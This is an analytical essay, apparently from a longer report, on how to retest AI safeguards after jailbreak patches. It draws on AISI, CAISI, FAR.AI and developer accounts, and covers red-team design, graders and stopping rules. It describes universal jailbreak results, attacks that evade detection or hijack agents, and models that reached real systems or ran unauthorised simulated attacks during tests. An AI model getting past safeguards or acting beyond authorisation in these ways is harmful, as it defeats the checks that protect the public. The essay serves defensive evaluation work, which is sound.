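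This result is compatible with the UK AI Security Institute's success against GPT-5.6. The institute's testers had grey-box access, which lets an attacker learn from each failure much faster. FAR.AI published its results after OpenAI had worked to fix the vulnerabilities that the institute had reported. FAR.AI probably tested the released system, in which case it faced stronger safeguards and had less information than the institute.

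An attacker outside the company would normally have FAR.AI's kind of access, not the institute's, so the leaderboard is the more realistic test of what such an attacker would have to spend today. The institute's access is more useful for finding weaknesses before someone else does, since real attackers have more time than a short evaluation allows and may eventually find the same weaknesses without that access.

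### Why separate teams miss the same things

A developer might hope to overcome blind spots by hiring several red teams that never speak to each other. Software engineers once had a similar hope for "N-version programming", in which programmers working separately each write a version of the same program, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong at once.

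*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the work with each other. The programs were for a simplified anti-missile system and had to decide whether radar signals came from a threat. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million further cases.

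Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed 1% of the time, the probability of eight independent programs failing on the same input in a million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000.

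Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone on a difficult problem tend to make the same mistakes, because some parts of the problem are harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

The same thing can happen to red teams. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, of which 80 are easy to find and 20 are hard. Two teams work separately, and each has a 95% chance of finding any easy weakness and a 20% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team finds 80 and misses 20. About 13 weaknesses, almost all of them hard, are missed by both teams, compared with about four if their misses were unrelated. Adding a third team with the same abilities would reduce the number missed by every team only to about ten.

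The developer would not discover the problem by comparing the teams' findings. On average, about 73 weaknesses would appear on both lists. A standard way to estimate the total is to multiply the lengths of the two lists and divide by the overlap, which gives 80 × 80 ÷ 73, or about 88. The teams have found 87 between them, so the developer would conclude that about one weakness was left when there were 13. The overlap is large because both teams found the easy weaknesses, so it doesn't show that the search was thorough.

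Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol show a similar clustering. Schneier gives a success rate of 3.1% for a single attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance, about 38% of cases would be broken within 15 attempts, but only 20.0% were. Some cases are probably much harder than others, so an attacker who has failed several times on one case is less likely than average to succeed on the next try.

Proving that two good teams are independent is also hard. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures for software that must almost never fail. A developer has a similar problem after several patches, when each team finds so few weaknesses that the overlap between their lists is mostly luck.

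A second team adds most when it can easily find weaknesses that the first team struggled to find, as Redwood's researchers did with the attacks their contractors had overlooked. Using separate organisations does not guarantee this. The four organisations that tested GPT-5.6 had the same kind of access, concentrated on universal jailbreaks and used the same criteria for success, much as the students had all worked from one specification. All four could have missed a weakness that lay outside those criteria or was hard to find with that access, even if they never communicated.

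## Repeated rounds between developers and outside institutes

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have repeatedly attacked the same developers' safeguards while the developers were changing them. Both are outsiders, but they are returning teams that depend on the developer for access, for the version they attack and often for what the public learns about the results.

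### OpenAI's rounds in 2025

In May 2025, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and AISI would attack again. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), these rounds continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and the August release of GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI worked through more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI.

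AISI had more than the usual grey-box access, including the policy wording, the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and versions of the main model with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards so that AISI could attack the remaining ones separately, which helps to identify the layer that needs a patch. But AISI also had to test the complete product, where it found configurations that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Attacks on a single filter would probably have missed these.

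OpenAI responded to some reports by fixing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. It also used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks both to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. That measurement replayed known attacks, and AISI searched for new ones when it attacked the next version.

OpenAI reports that, by the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. In AISI's view, a universal jailbreak of the full system now required sophisticated techniques, and an attacker developing one would trigger so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably notice and ban them. This is plausible, but the rounds did not test it, because OpenAI had turned off account bans for AISI. The effect of bans would also depend on how easily an attacker could open new accounts. AISI was also judging a system it had helped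 repair, although it had no product to sell.

CAISI's work that July was closer to ordinary computer security. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent and attacked the released version. It found two vulnerabilities, which it at first thought were useless to an attacker. CAISI later combined them with an attack that hijacks an AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

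OpenAI does not say whether CAISI tried the attack again. Checking this fix would have taken little effort, since an attack that works half the time has only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row on an unpatched system.

### Successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers

The same two institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests before and after deployment, on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic supplied models with no, partial and full protection, so the testers could develop an attack against the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer. They also saw the classifiers' scores and could tell whether a failed attempt had come close.

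One universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's usual detection methods. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to remove the underlying class of vulnerability instead of blocking only that jailbreak. This is the right kind of patch for an attack family, but Anthropic does not report how well later attacks from the same family worked, so outsiders can't judge how much of the family the new design stopped.

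The institutes also built an automated system that improves attacks step by step. Shortly before Anthropic published its account, the system turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards. An old jailbreak that scores poorly when replayed may therefore need only a few revisions to work again.

Anthropic gave the testers its documented vulnerabilities, specific prohibited requests and the criteria for evaluating answers. The testers therefore did not have to start from scratch, but the retest relied on some of the developer's scenarios and on its grading criteria. The institutes' national-security specialists offer some protection against shared blind spots, and Anthropic credits the institutes with testing its assumptions about what evidence its threat models need.

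### The unverified final version of GPT-5.5

When OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI attacked the model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent.

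OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI gave the same explanation. OpenAI's system card does not describe the problem, so readers can't tell whether the faulty version was easier or harder to attack than the released one.

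OpenAI had other evidence about the released version. The final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from separate campaigns that OpenAI had run with external red teams, but this check covered only attacks that OpenAI already knew about. The system card does not report whether AISI's six-hour jailbreak still worked.

AISI didn't retest the final version of GPT-5.5, but it would probably have broken that version too, although it might have needed more than six hours. By December 2025, AISI had broken every system whose safeguards it had tested. In the months after GPT-5.5's release, it also broke GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI estimates that the model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models.

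### A jailbreak in every round for GPT-5.6

According to OpenAI, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often developing them within hours. Some allowed the model to carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The jailbreaks also appeared not to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks, so an attacker would have had nearly full use of its skills.

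By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, a more cautious claim than its statement that it mitigated all the findings from its private testers. Each new round gave AISI a chance to attack the repairs from the previous one. OpenAI's system card mentions no outside check of the repairs that followed the last round.

AISI expected "similar" jailbreaks to surface, which suggests that it did not think OpenAI's patches had stopped whole attack families. However, "similar" could also mean similar in effect.

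OpenAI's own tests suggest that its cyber safeguards were less reliable than its biological ones. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases. Legitimate security work also often looks like an attack, which limits how aggressively a developer can block suspicious requests.

The outside tests up to July 2026 can be compared as follows:

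| Safeguards | Outside attackers | What they attacked | Last published result | Outside check of the last fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | AISI | Successive prototypes and the full product | Jailbreaks still possible, with much more effort | Repeated tests, but no clean final result |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | The released product | Attack worked about half the time | None reported |
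| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | AISI and CAISI | Several versions, before and after release | A new universal jailbreak | Fix still in progress |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | AISI | A version before the final updates | Universal jailbreak in six hours | Prevented by a configuration problem |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | AISI | Several versions before release | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None reported |

None of these accounts ends with an institute attacking the final version and failing to break it. The public evidence that the safeguards improved is that AISI needed more effort to break them.

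### Later models and control over publication

OpenAI retested some of its fixes on GPT-6 Astra. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes replaying jailbreaks from previous testing periods and running new searches with its latest internal attackers. The new searches were not an outside check, because OpenAI's own programs ran them.

On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share Astra did not refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals, whereas AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also had to get past the filters around the model. The results are encouraging for one layer of the safeguards, but they don't show whether AISI could still break the whole system.

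AISI's published tests of the Astra models don't settle this either. In September 2026, it measured how often Astra carried out simulated attacks that nobody had authorised. AISI ran this test with the cyber classifiers switched off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra a simulated company network to break into. This model also lacked the public version's guardrails, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both tests help estimate the harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, but neither retests the safeguards.

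None of the posts that AISI had published by late October 2026 has a title announcing a safeguard retest of GPT-5.6 or a later model. AISI may still have done one. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute had until then shared its results mostly within government and with AI companies.

Even when results become public, the details often come from the developer. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short statement that refers readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the 2025 rounds. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, did the same.

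Private evaluators have worked under stricter terms. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Redwood Research also ran a pilot review at OpenAI that summer. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said afterwards that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes and OpenAI could redact their public summary.

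OpenAI accepted more open terms in November 2026 for an assessment by Apollo Research, another evaluator. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

Control over publication matters most when the result favors the developer. OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that AISI broke GPT-5.6 in every round, so readers can largely trust that statement. A report that testers failed to break a model in one round would be much weaker evidence if the developer could choose which rounds to publish, because it might have left out rounds in which they succeeded.

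### When the same team keeps succeeding, and when it stops

By July 2026, AISI had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards for more than a year. This experience doesn't weaken the finding that its experts kept succeeding.

AISI's familiarity with the system makes its repeated success more worrying for OpenAI in one respect. OpenAI had based many of its patches on AISI's earlier findings, so they should have worked particularly well against AISI's methods. If AISI could still find a universal jailbreak within hours, another skilled team with the same access probably could too, especially with methods OpenAI had not seen.

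The record is weaker evidence of what will happen in the next round. OpenAI does not say how many rounds it meant by "several". If there were three, and AISI had the same independent chance of success in each, three successes would be consistent with a chance as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. It is still reasonable for AISI to expect more jailbreaks, because it also has experience with other systems.

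If AISI had found nothing in the following round, the result would have been ambiguous. OpenAI might have fixed the general weakness or only blocked AISI's usual methods, or AISI might have had less time or access than before.

A failed search can become much weaker evidence that a system is strong in later rounds, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team has an 80% chance of breaking a weak system in its first round and no chance of breaking a strong one. If the team fails, the odds that the system is strong rise fivefold. Several rounds later, the developer has blocked the team's favourite methods, and the team's chance of breaking a system that is still weak against other attackers has dropped to 30%. A failure now raises the odds only 1.4-fold. Three such failures would raise them about threefold if the rounds were independent, which is less than the single failure in the first round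 did. A success in any round would prove the system weak.

A red team's failure to break a system after several successful attacks is not enough to show a trend towards safety. The failure is stronger evidence if a team using different methods also fails.

### Hours to the first break

Because AISI kept succeeding, counting its successful rounds could not show whether the developers had made progress. AISI therefore also measures the expert time it needs to find a strong universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as strong if the prohibited information it draws out is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide.

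The best-known comparison comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It covers biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but they needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second. AISI's claim of a 40-fold increase refers to this difference in time.

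The kind of attack is at least as informative as the number of hours. Anyone who had read about the public weakness could have tried it on the first system, but attacking the second required original work. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts. AISI did not name the systems or say that they came from the same developer, so the difference between them can't be attributed to any particular patch.

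The size of the increase is also very uncertain if each time comes from a single search, as seems likely from AISI's description. If two systems were equally hard to break and each search had a constant chance of success per hour, one search would still take at least 40 times as long as the other in about 5% of pairs. Real searches may be more predictable, and the move from a public attack to a new one is further evidence of progress. The second system was probably harder to break, but the true factor could be far from 40.

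Differences between targets are almost as large as the reported trend. The table combines several approximate times that AISI's Xander Davies gave in a talk for FAR.AI (*State of Jailbreaks*, 2025) with AISI's published figures and the later results for OpenAI's models.

| Target | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Biological misuse, earlier of two systems | 10 minutes |
| Biological misuse, system released six months later | Over 7 hours |
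| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Latest models from different developers | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, cybersecurity | Often "within hours" |

In Davies's example, the same model took about 30 times longer to break for biological misuse than for other harms. A developer could therefore report a large improvement without patching anything, by testing a lightly defended category in one round and a heavily defended one in the next. Similarly, the seven-hour result in the table concerned biology and GPT-5.5's six-hour result concerned cybersecurity, so the difference between them is not evidence that safeguards weakened.

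The two cybersecurity results are closer to each other, but OpenAI gives no exact time for GPT-5.6 and does not say what access AISI had to GPT-5.5. If AISI saw more of the safeguards the second time, attacks on a weaker system could have taken as long as attacks on a stronger one with less visible safeguards.

Attackers also get better. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours recorded for the next test may not include the time spent building such a tool. A stable attack time could therefore mean that safeguards had not improved, or that both safeguards and attackers had.

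The number of hours an expert spends on a jailbreak also doesn't measure how visible the attack was. In the 2025 rounds with OpenAI, the number of moderation flags was an important sign of improvement, because each flag gives a developer a chance to catch the attacker. A jailbreak that takes five hours and triggers no flags could be more dangerous than one that takes three hours and triggers hundreds, if the developer acts on the flags.

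A patch to a monitor may also become less effective when the developer changes the main model. AISI found little relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. A more capable model can be easier to misuse if it can process a language or encoding that the monitor cannot. The old jailbreaks could still fail on the new system while new ones work because of this gap, so the developer needs to search for new jailbreaks after a model upgrade, even if the safeguards stay the same.

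AISI could separate the effect of better safeguards from that of better attackers as Redwood Research did with its contractors, by having several experts attack an old version and the new one over the same period. The experts would need the same access and the same prohibited requests for both versions.

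## Ways to keep a retest independent, and what they cost

Having experts attack the old and new versions over the same period controls for attackers who improve between rounds. It doesn't help when the developer has trained the new version on the same kinds of attack, or when the same grader scores both the training and the test. Other designs address these problems, but they cost money, take time, or leave known weaknesses open.

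### Holding back whole attack families

Keeping a random fifth of the findings out of the patch does little to make the retest independent. If a family contains ten attacks, the chance that all ten land in the held-back fifth is about one in ten million, so the model will almost certainly train on close relatives of every attack in the test. GPT-Red's held-out sets had a similar weakness, because OpenAI split them by strength and by domain, and the same strategy could appear on both sides of a split.

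The stronger design keeps entire families of attacks out of training. Before the patch, someone who doesn't train the model sorts the findings into families by why they work, then randomly picks which families to hold back. If the trainers chose, they might pick families they already expected the model to resist. After the patch, the testers run the held-back attacks on both the patched and unpatched models.

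Sorting attacks into families can go wrong because nobody fully knows why an attack works. CSET suggests using edit distance, which measures how much two texts differ, to compare the prompts that get past different versions of a model. The same measure could catch held-back attacks that nearly copy a training attack, but it could miss attacks from the same family that share almost no words.

Many attacks also combine several techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's full account of its July 2026 tests, describes attacks built from a list of 67 techniques. To hold back one technique, a developer has to remove every attack that uses it from the training set. If two techniques each appear in half of the attacks, independently of each other, holding back both leaves only a quarter of the attacks for training.

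Even a thousand attacks from one held-back family test only one unfamiliar family, and the model might fail against another. A developer could train several versions of the model, holding back a different family from each, then test each version on the family it wasn't trained on and average the results. This requires an extra training run for every family, and it tests the patching method rather than the released model.

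### A second team without the first team's reports

A second team is less likely to repeat the first team's search if it hasn't read the first team's reports. The developer gives the second team the system and a definition of success, and neither team sees the other's findings until both have finished. The developer pays for some duplicated work, since the second team will rediscover weaknesses that the first already reported. The briefing can also make the second team less independent, for example if the developer tells it to concentrate on the topics where the first team succeeded.

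Two teams that never communicate may still use the same techniques. Timm and colleagues compared 1,000 random combinations of techniques with 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose from the same list. The red-teamer's set contained 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, against 63 in the random set. But the two sets' success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across the two models that broke and five types of harm. They conclude that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective but did not uncover different ones. A second team should therefore bring its own techniques, which is one advantage of a public competition.

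Evaluators can share faulty test scenarios too. A commentary in SC Media describes incidents in which AI models reached real systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated. Irregular, a testing company, found that the incidents its customers had disclosed came from the same problem in one evaluation scenario. Those customers had hired an outside evaluator, but their tests still shared an error.

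### Estimating what two teams have missed

The teams' lists can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose that the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team has found 5 of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it is equally good at finding all the other flaws, then its 15 are a quarter of the total:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ flaws in common = 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

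The teams have found 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain. If the teams had 10 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 30, and they would have found 25 of those, leaving about 5.

Small overlaps make the estimate unstable. With 4 flaws in common instead of 5, the estimated total would be 75, and with 6 it would be 50. With none in common, the formula would give no estimate.

Shared habits cause a more serious error because they enlarge the overlap, just as a mix of easy and hard weaknesses does. Suppose the system has 60 flaws, but only 30 belong to families that either team thinks of trying. The teams search those 30 independently, and one finds 20 while the other finds 15. On average, 10 flaws will appear on both lists, so the formula gives a total of 30. The teams have then found 25 different flaws between them, and the developer expects 5 more when 35 remain.

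The estimate will instead be too high if one team specialises in biology and the other in cybersecurity, because they will have few findings in common. But when two teams have similar training and tools, the developer should treat the estimate as a minimum.

The result also depends on which findings count as the same flaw. Requiring their wording to match would leave the teams with almost no findings in common and make the total look very large, while counting all role-play attacks as one flaw would make it look small. Someone outside both teams should set the rule before seeing the lists. Counting families of attacks makes more sense than counting individual attacks, since a good patch stops a whole family, but it leaves smaller numbers to work with. Both teams have to attack the same version, because a patch between the two searches would remove flaws that only the first team had a chance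 to find.

### Keeping the testers' methods from the trainers

Testers can report what a model did wrong without revealing the attacks they used. For example, they might tell the people who train the model that it gave dangerous biological advice late in long conversations. Without the attack text to train on, the trainers have to address the general weakness. The testers keep the attacks and run them again after the patch.

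The trainers may get the attacks anyway, because a developer's monitoring systems normally record what testers type, and flagged conversations can end up in the training data for the next filter. The testing agreement therefore has to bar the developer from using any data from the testers' accounts for training.

Withholding the attack's details from the trainers makes repairs harder. A vague report may lead them to patch the wrong layer or to make the model refuse every long conversation about biology. One compromise is for a security engineer who doesn't train the model to read the full attack and describe the weakness to the trainers in general terms. However, a more useful description also makes the attack a less independent test.

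Attacks also tend to stay secret for only one round. FAR.AI gave AI companies an unredacted version of its report before publication so that they could improve their security. Any company that used it may now have patched the attacks that FAR.AI ran. FAR.AI can easily build new ones, because its list of techniques allows more than 100 million combinations. Similarly, Timm and colleagues expect developers to have patched the exact text of widely circulated jailbreaks, so they write new attacks that use the same underlying mechanisms.

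### A grader that played no part in the patch

The developer can regrade the answers with a second grader that was not used in training or to choose between patches. A model from another company is a cheap option, but people still need to check a sample of its verdicts without knowing which version of the system gave each answer.

FAR.AI's tests show how much a grader's errors can matter. An attack counted as successful only if the response passed three automated graders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. FAR.AI's staff then labelled 600 responses by hand and found that the graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, and 33% in biology. The staff rechecked only the responses where they and the graders disagreed, so this step could raise the measured agreement but not lower it.

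FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. If the graders missed a third of all successes in biology, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and usually fall short. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't affect the comparison between models, and the differences they found are large enough to make that plausible. A developer that used the same threshold to retest a patch would have to be more careful, because a small change in the model's style could push a working jailbreak's measured score below 75%, and it would no longer count as universal.

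This problem is harder to detect in well-defended models. Testers need successful attacks to measure how many the grader misses, and a good patch leaves few. They can add answers from the unpatched model, but the patched model's harmful answers may look different.

### Testing the version that users will get

The results of a retest may not apply to the released system if the developer changes it after the test. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, and AISI could not verify the final version. The developer should freeze the model, filters, policy wording and settings, have the testers attack that combination, and release it unchanged.

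The SC Media commentary recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the configuration of the model and its safeguards and the version of the testing software. If someone discovers a mistake months later, the evaluator can work out which results it affects. Such details also help readers interpret results. In FAR.AI's report, Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 with a lower limit on answer length than Grok 4.5. They found that the limit might have cut off fewer than 0.1% of responses, so readers can rule it out as an explanation for differences between the two models.

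A single frozen version may not represent everything a developer sells. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers, and recommends reporting the adequacy of safeguards separately for each major configuration.

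Freezing a version delays its release. If the testers break the frozen version, the delay grows because the developer's patch creates another untested system. The developer can keep this cycle from repeating indefinitely by deciding beforehand which changes need a fresh search and which need only a replay. A retrained filter would need a fresh search, while a replay might be enough for a corrected setting that affects nothing else.

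### Fixing the budget and the stopping rule

A developer that can decide when to stop testing can get a passing result even if its patches don't work. Suppose each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, and the system passes if 100 attempts in a row fail. One run of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of passing. If the developer makes a useless patch and retests after each run that doesn't pass, it has a 90% chance of passing within five runs. Anyone who saw only the last run would think that the final patch had worked.

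The testers and the developer should agree in advance on the number of attempts, the number of runs and what counts as success, and leave a copy of the plan with an outsider. Every run then goes into the published result, including the ones before the last patch.

FAR.AI fixed its budget at 1,500 attacks per model and applied the same thresholds to all models, which made it possible to compare Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. The attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, so a retest that covered only biology would have looked like a complete success.

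A fixed budget may run out just as an attacker is close to succeeding. Testers can complete the agreed attempts, record the result, and then keep going without a limit. If they report the two phases separately, readers get both a fair comparison and the results of a more determined search.

### Reporting attempts, access and cost

A report that testers found no jailbreak means little without the number of attempts. None of the 1,000 random combinations FAR.AI tried was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, probably less than 0.3% of all combinations would have counted as universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test. With 100 million combinations, there could still be almost 300,000 working jailbreaks, though an attacker choosing at random would rarely find one.

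Such results are easier to compare when they include the cost of the search, or the hours of work if the testers are human. Timm and colleagues estimate that a random search would cost about $58 for each universal jailbreak it found on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating what an attacker would actually pay.

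The report should also describe what the testers could see and which safeguards the developer had switched off. None of this requires publishing the attacks, but it lets competitors and journalists easily compare products, which may be one reason developers often leave it out.

### When a held-back finding leaves a hole open

Several of these designs ask a developer to know about a weakness and not fix it. If the system is already in use, an attacker may find the same weakness before the retest is over. The developer has at least four ways out:

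| Approach | The hole during the retest | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Block the attack with a filter but keep it out of training | Closed to the recorded attack, perhaps open to rewordings | The attack can test only the model behind the filter, not the whole product |
| Hold the finding back until the retest, then patch it | Open | The released version differs from the tested one, and the finding is used up |
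| Patch it at once and look for new attacks | Closed, if the patch works | A direct before-and-after comparison, and the cost of a new search |
| Patch the public model, but train a private copy without the finding | Closed, if the patch works | The cost of extra training, and direct evidence about the public model |

A filter is quick to add, but testers then need to switch it off to find out whether the model itself has improved. The filter must also be narrow, because blocking the whole family of attacks amounts to patching the family, and retesting the product would then measure nothing.

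The best time to hold a finding back until the retest is before release, when outsiders can't reach the system. The final patch still needs its own replay of the known attacks and a short search for new ones.

New attacks are the safest choice for the public but usually the most expensive. They may also be weaker or stronger than the old ones, so testers should try them on the unpatched model too. Testing the private copy avoids this problem because testers can use the original finding. This test shows whether the developer's training method generalises to an attack left out of training, although the public model might behave differently.

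The two-team comparison helps to judge the risk of delaying a patch. In the example with 5 flaws in common, the second team independently found a quarter of the first team's flaws. An outside attacker of similar skill might therefore have roughly a one-in-four chance of finding any flaw the developer left unpatched, and there could be many such attackers. For a public system that could help someone build a weapon, a cleaner test doesn't justify this risk, and the developer should patch immediately and pay for a new search.

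### Deep access and distance from the developer

Testers with deep access are stronger attackers, but they usually get that access by working closely with the developer. They may attend its meetings, adopt its view of which attacks matter and hope to be invited back. A team that works separately from the developer avoids these influences but gives up the access.

Payment-card companies have faced the same choice with penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) finds very little value in tests where the client gives no information beforehand, because they may take more time and money. It requires independent testers to be organisationally separate from the people who manage the system, but allows them to know the system in detail.

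AI developers could adopt this distinction by giving testers documents, filter verdicts and model versions without safeguards, while letting them choose their own scenarios and publish their own conclusions. The documents may still influence where testers look. To measure how much the access matters, a team could first attack for a fixed number of hours with only what an ordinary user has, then continue with the internal information. The team would also have had practice by the second stage, so not all of the difference in results would come from access.

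### What the rules require

The clearest duty to retest comes from outside AI, in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), which covers organisations that handle card data. They must correct the exploitable weaknesses a penetration test finds, according to the risk each poses, and then repeat the testing to verify the corrections. They also need a new penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change to their systems.

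PCI DSS allows an organisation's own staff to do this work if they are qualified and organisationally independent. The 2015 guidance, written for an earlier version of the standard, adds that an outside company assessing an organisation's compliance can't also test systems it helped install, maintain or support. A red team that designs a developer's safeguards would come close to breaking that rule. One that only reports weaknesses, like Microsoft's, would be further from breaking it.

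Under the guidance, the original tester should check the fixes, so this retest mostly replays the earlier attacks, and the yearly test provides the fresh search. All changes need retesting, but whether to retest the whole system depends on a risk assessment. The tester may attack a separate copy, but the organisation must make the corrections on the live system and have the testing repeated. According to the guidance, one vulnerability may also be a sign of similar ones elsewhere, which is a good argument for patching whole families of vulnerabilities.

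Its suggested retest report is much less detailed. It contains a summary, the dates of the two tests, the original findings and the retest results, but has no place for the number of new attacks the tester tried. The PCI Security Standards Council considers a test that finds nothing "typically indicative of shortcomings of the penetration tester". That is too harsh for a system that has already been through many rounds of repair, but it is a reasonable starting assumption if nobody has checked whether the tester can break a weak system.

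Timm and colleagues set out FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards in the same report as their results. Under the standard, no "known or readily discoverable" version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably work for biological, chemical, cyber and similar threats, so a developer can't meet it by blocking only the recorded attacks. The standard doesn't require a retest after a fix or specify who does the testing, although FAR.AI plans to test each major new model itself. It also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so a model can meet it without being tested against the kind of attack that broke most of the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. Timm and colleagues separately recommend that developers turn the jailbreaks they find into reusable templates for future tests, which would extend a replay to new wordings.

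Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. The Code allows exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. External evaluators bring new attackers to a test, but their results are out of date if the developer later patches the model.

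Illinois has gone further on audits with SB 315, a law signed in July 2026 that requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The bill's summary also lists published safety frameworks that address third-party evaluations, and transparency reports before the release of new or substantially modified models, but it does not mention retesting a fix (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

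A compliance audit may confirm that a developer followed its own published framework, but that is different from retesting a patch. If the framework requires only that old attacks be replayed after a patch, the developer could pass the audit without anyone searching for new ones. The audit would be more useful if the framework followed PCI DSS in requiring a repeat test after every fix and a new search after every significant change.

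### A checklist for reading a published retest

1. **Version.** Did the testers attack the version that users have, and has the developer changed it since?
2. **Attacks.** Were they recorded attacks, new wordings or a fresh search? Did any come from families that the developer kept out of the patch?
3. **Attackers.** Had the testers worked on the system before, seen earlier findings or helped with the fixes?
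4. **Access.** What could they see, and which safeguards were switched off?
5. **Effort.** How many attempts, hours or dollars did they spend, and did they set the limit in advance?
6. **Comparison.** Did the same testers also attack the unpatched version, with the same budget, and could they break it?
7. **Grader.** Did the grader also play a part in training? Did people check both the successes and the failures that it recorded?
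8. **Usefulness.** Does the patched system still do harmless tasks, including ones that resemble attacks?
9. **Publication.** Who decided which rounds and results to publish?
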